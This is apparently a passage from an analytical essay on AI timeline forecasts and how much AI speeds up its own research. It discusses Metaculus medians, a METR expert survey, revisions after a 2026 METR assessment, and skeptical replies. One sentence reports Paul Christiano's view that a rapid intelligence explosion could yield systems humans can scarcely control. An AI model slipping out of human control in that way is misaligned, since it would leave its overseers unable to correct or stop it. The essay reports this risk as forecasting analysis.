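The other danger is assuming that the old pace would continue by itself. Past progress depended on rapid growth in chips and staff, which may slow down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the scenario's climb from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, so progress would be slower still before they counted AI's help. (Later data raised the 65% to about 75%.)

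METR's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If efficiency kept growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, AI would reach 99% automation in September 2031. If outside inputs grow more slowly and AI helps more, the date is early 2033. By then efficiency is growing 2.6-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold if AI's help had stopped growing, so the extra help makes up for only a small part of the slowdown from fivefold. By this model, a forecaster who extended the old trend to 2031 and then subtracted nine months for AI's help would be about two years too early.

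Cotra pointed out that even with steady growth in chips and staff, AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain a faster pace of progress. Extending Anthropic's 2026 progress in a straight line therefore already assumes that AI will help more in future, so the resulting date includes the effect of feedback.

### The gap between weak and general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts are less informative about feedback because they cover when milestones will happen, not how much AI will contribute to them. They also appear to contradict one another. In October 2025, the central estimate for the first weakly general AI moved from mid-August to mid-October 2027. The central estimate that month for fully general AI was October 2033, about six years later (Barnett, 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). But forecasters answering casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created,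 how many months will it be*, expected superintelligence only 32.6 months after weakly general AI. That would put superintelligence in mid-2030, more than three years before fully general AI.

In the 2026 snapshot described earlier, the same addition put superintelligence only ten months before general AI.

Definitions could explain some of the mismatch. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires, among other things, that a system reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions and participants can exchange text, images and audio. A superintelligence should be able to pass, but somebody has to hold the test and announce the result, and a company may have no interest in training its best model to imitate a person. The formal date for general AI could therefore be later than the arrival of a system that meets the criteria. This delay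 might explain a difference of months, but hardly one of more than three years.

A larger part may come from adding numbers that don't add. A median date plus a median gap doesn't generally give the median date of the later event. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, with dates in years from now:

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence |
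|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

General AI arrives a year before superintelligence in all three futures. The only mistake in this example is adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 years, five years before the median date for general AI.

The real forecasts have the long tails that produce this result. In late October 2025, the range was April 2026 to July 2031 for weak AGI and about 9 months to 11 years for the gap. The forecasts also came from different crowds, with 332 people forecasting the gap and about 1,800 forecasting the date of general AI. So the mismatch is not good evidence that forecasters contradict themselves, although some may.

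Forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, gave a central estimate of 22.4 months between weak AGI and a "superintelligent oracle". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, so it makes sense for people to expect it sooner. People who forecast gaps this short probably assume that AI speeds up its own development, but we can't tell from the questions how much that assumption shortens the gap.

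### How likely forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, directly about acceleration. The respondents estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

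The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

Two years at triple speed would do six years' work, so such a period would bring human-level AGI four years closer if at least six years' work remained. Multiplying those four years by each group's probability of such a period gives an average reduction of 0.8 years for the experts and 0.3 years for the superforecasters. These averages leave out smaller accelerations and anything after the two years. They also count acceleration from any cause, not just AI's help.

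METR then asked what the forecasters would think if AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median more than doubled, to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared, which suggests they had disagreed largely about whether AI would become that good at research. Tests with day-long tasks would not have had this effect, because many forecasters already expected AI to do very well on them by 2027.

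The experts' small change is harder to interpret. They did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They may have thought AI could beat people at month-long projects but still need them for other parts of research. There were also only eight experts, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the median could have barely changed even if individuals changed their minds a lot.

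The survey now looks somewhat too cautious about where AI progress is heading, though it's too early to say the forecasters were wrong. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The survey's threshold is three times the speed of an earlier period, sustained for two years.

### Who brought their dates forward in November 2026

That estimate prompted most of the November revisions. Because of Anthropic's redactions, forecasters outside the company had to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Several of them then revised their forecasts in the same direction, but they were mostly responding to one assessment, so their agreement counts for less than if each had found separate evidence.

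The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes to its forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

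Several simple extrapolations support a date close to the one Lifland and colleagues forecast. Extrapolating the labour gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff may be overestimating their gains, but also that growth may be faster than their exponential extrapolation assumes.

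The full model deserves less confidence. To get the February 2027 median, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, and they haven't worked out why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast dates became later.

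Paul Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies don't slow down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He thinks a rapid intelligence explosion could produce systems that people have very little chance of controlling. These views are compatible with his 2018 argument for a "slow takeoff", which didn't imply that the last stage would take long. Patel has also shortened his own forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, because of the parallel with mathematics described earlier.

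In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI soon automating all AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. AI turned out to be better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. Davidson also thinks a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power holds research back. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some improvements may appear only when training runs get larger. The argument about labour also depends on METR's explanation of the doubling, and extra chips may have caused part of it.

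Some forecasters had shortened their timelines before the assessment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because of AI's performance on huge software projects whose results are easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that others should also have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their faster internal pace. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

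### Who didn't

Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely agreed with METR's findings, objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that faster progress towards automated AI research doesn't show what happens once that research is automated. People with long timelines often expect the hard step to be going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything, for instance because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR's assessment has no evidence on that step.

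Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers as much as they report. Suppose it makes each of them seven times as fast, well below the twelvefold gain in the October poll. By Greenblatt's formula, the company should then prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its best AI:

1 − 7^(−0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.91

It should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers, because many people working in parallel add less than a few people working faster. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff would reject both trades.

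OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to the company's results, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from those answers that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. OpenAI's question is better than asking researchers how many times faster AI makes them, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But the 1.3 is relative to GPT-5.2, an older model, so it leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher, though not by much.

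Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its newest public models have largely caught up. This counts against the idea that a company with a small lead can use AI to pull away from everyone else. It is weaker evidence against feedback in general, because DeepMind's researchers use AI too.

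Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept his median forecast for full automation at 2040. In a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself explosively with a fixed supply of chips and little new outside data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this self-improvement would continue through many orders of magnitude before fading.

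Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. That is compatible with a median of 2040 if Erdil expects the feedback either to become explosive within a few years or to leave more than a decade of work to do.
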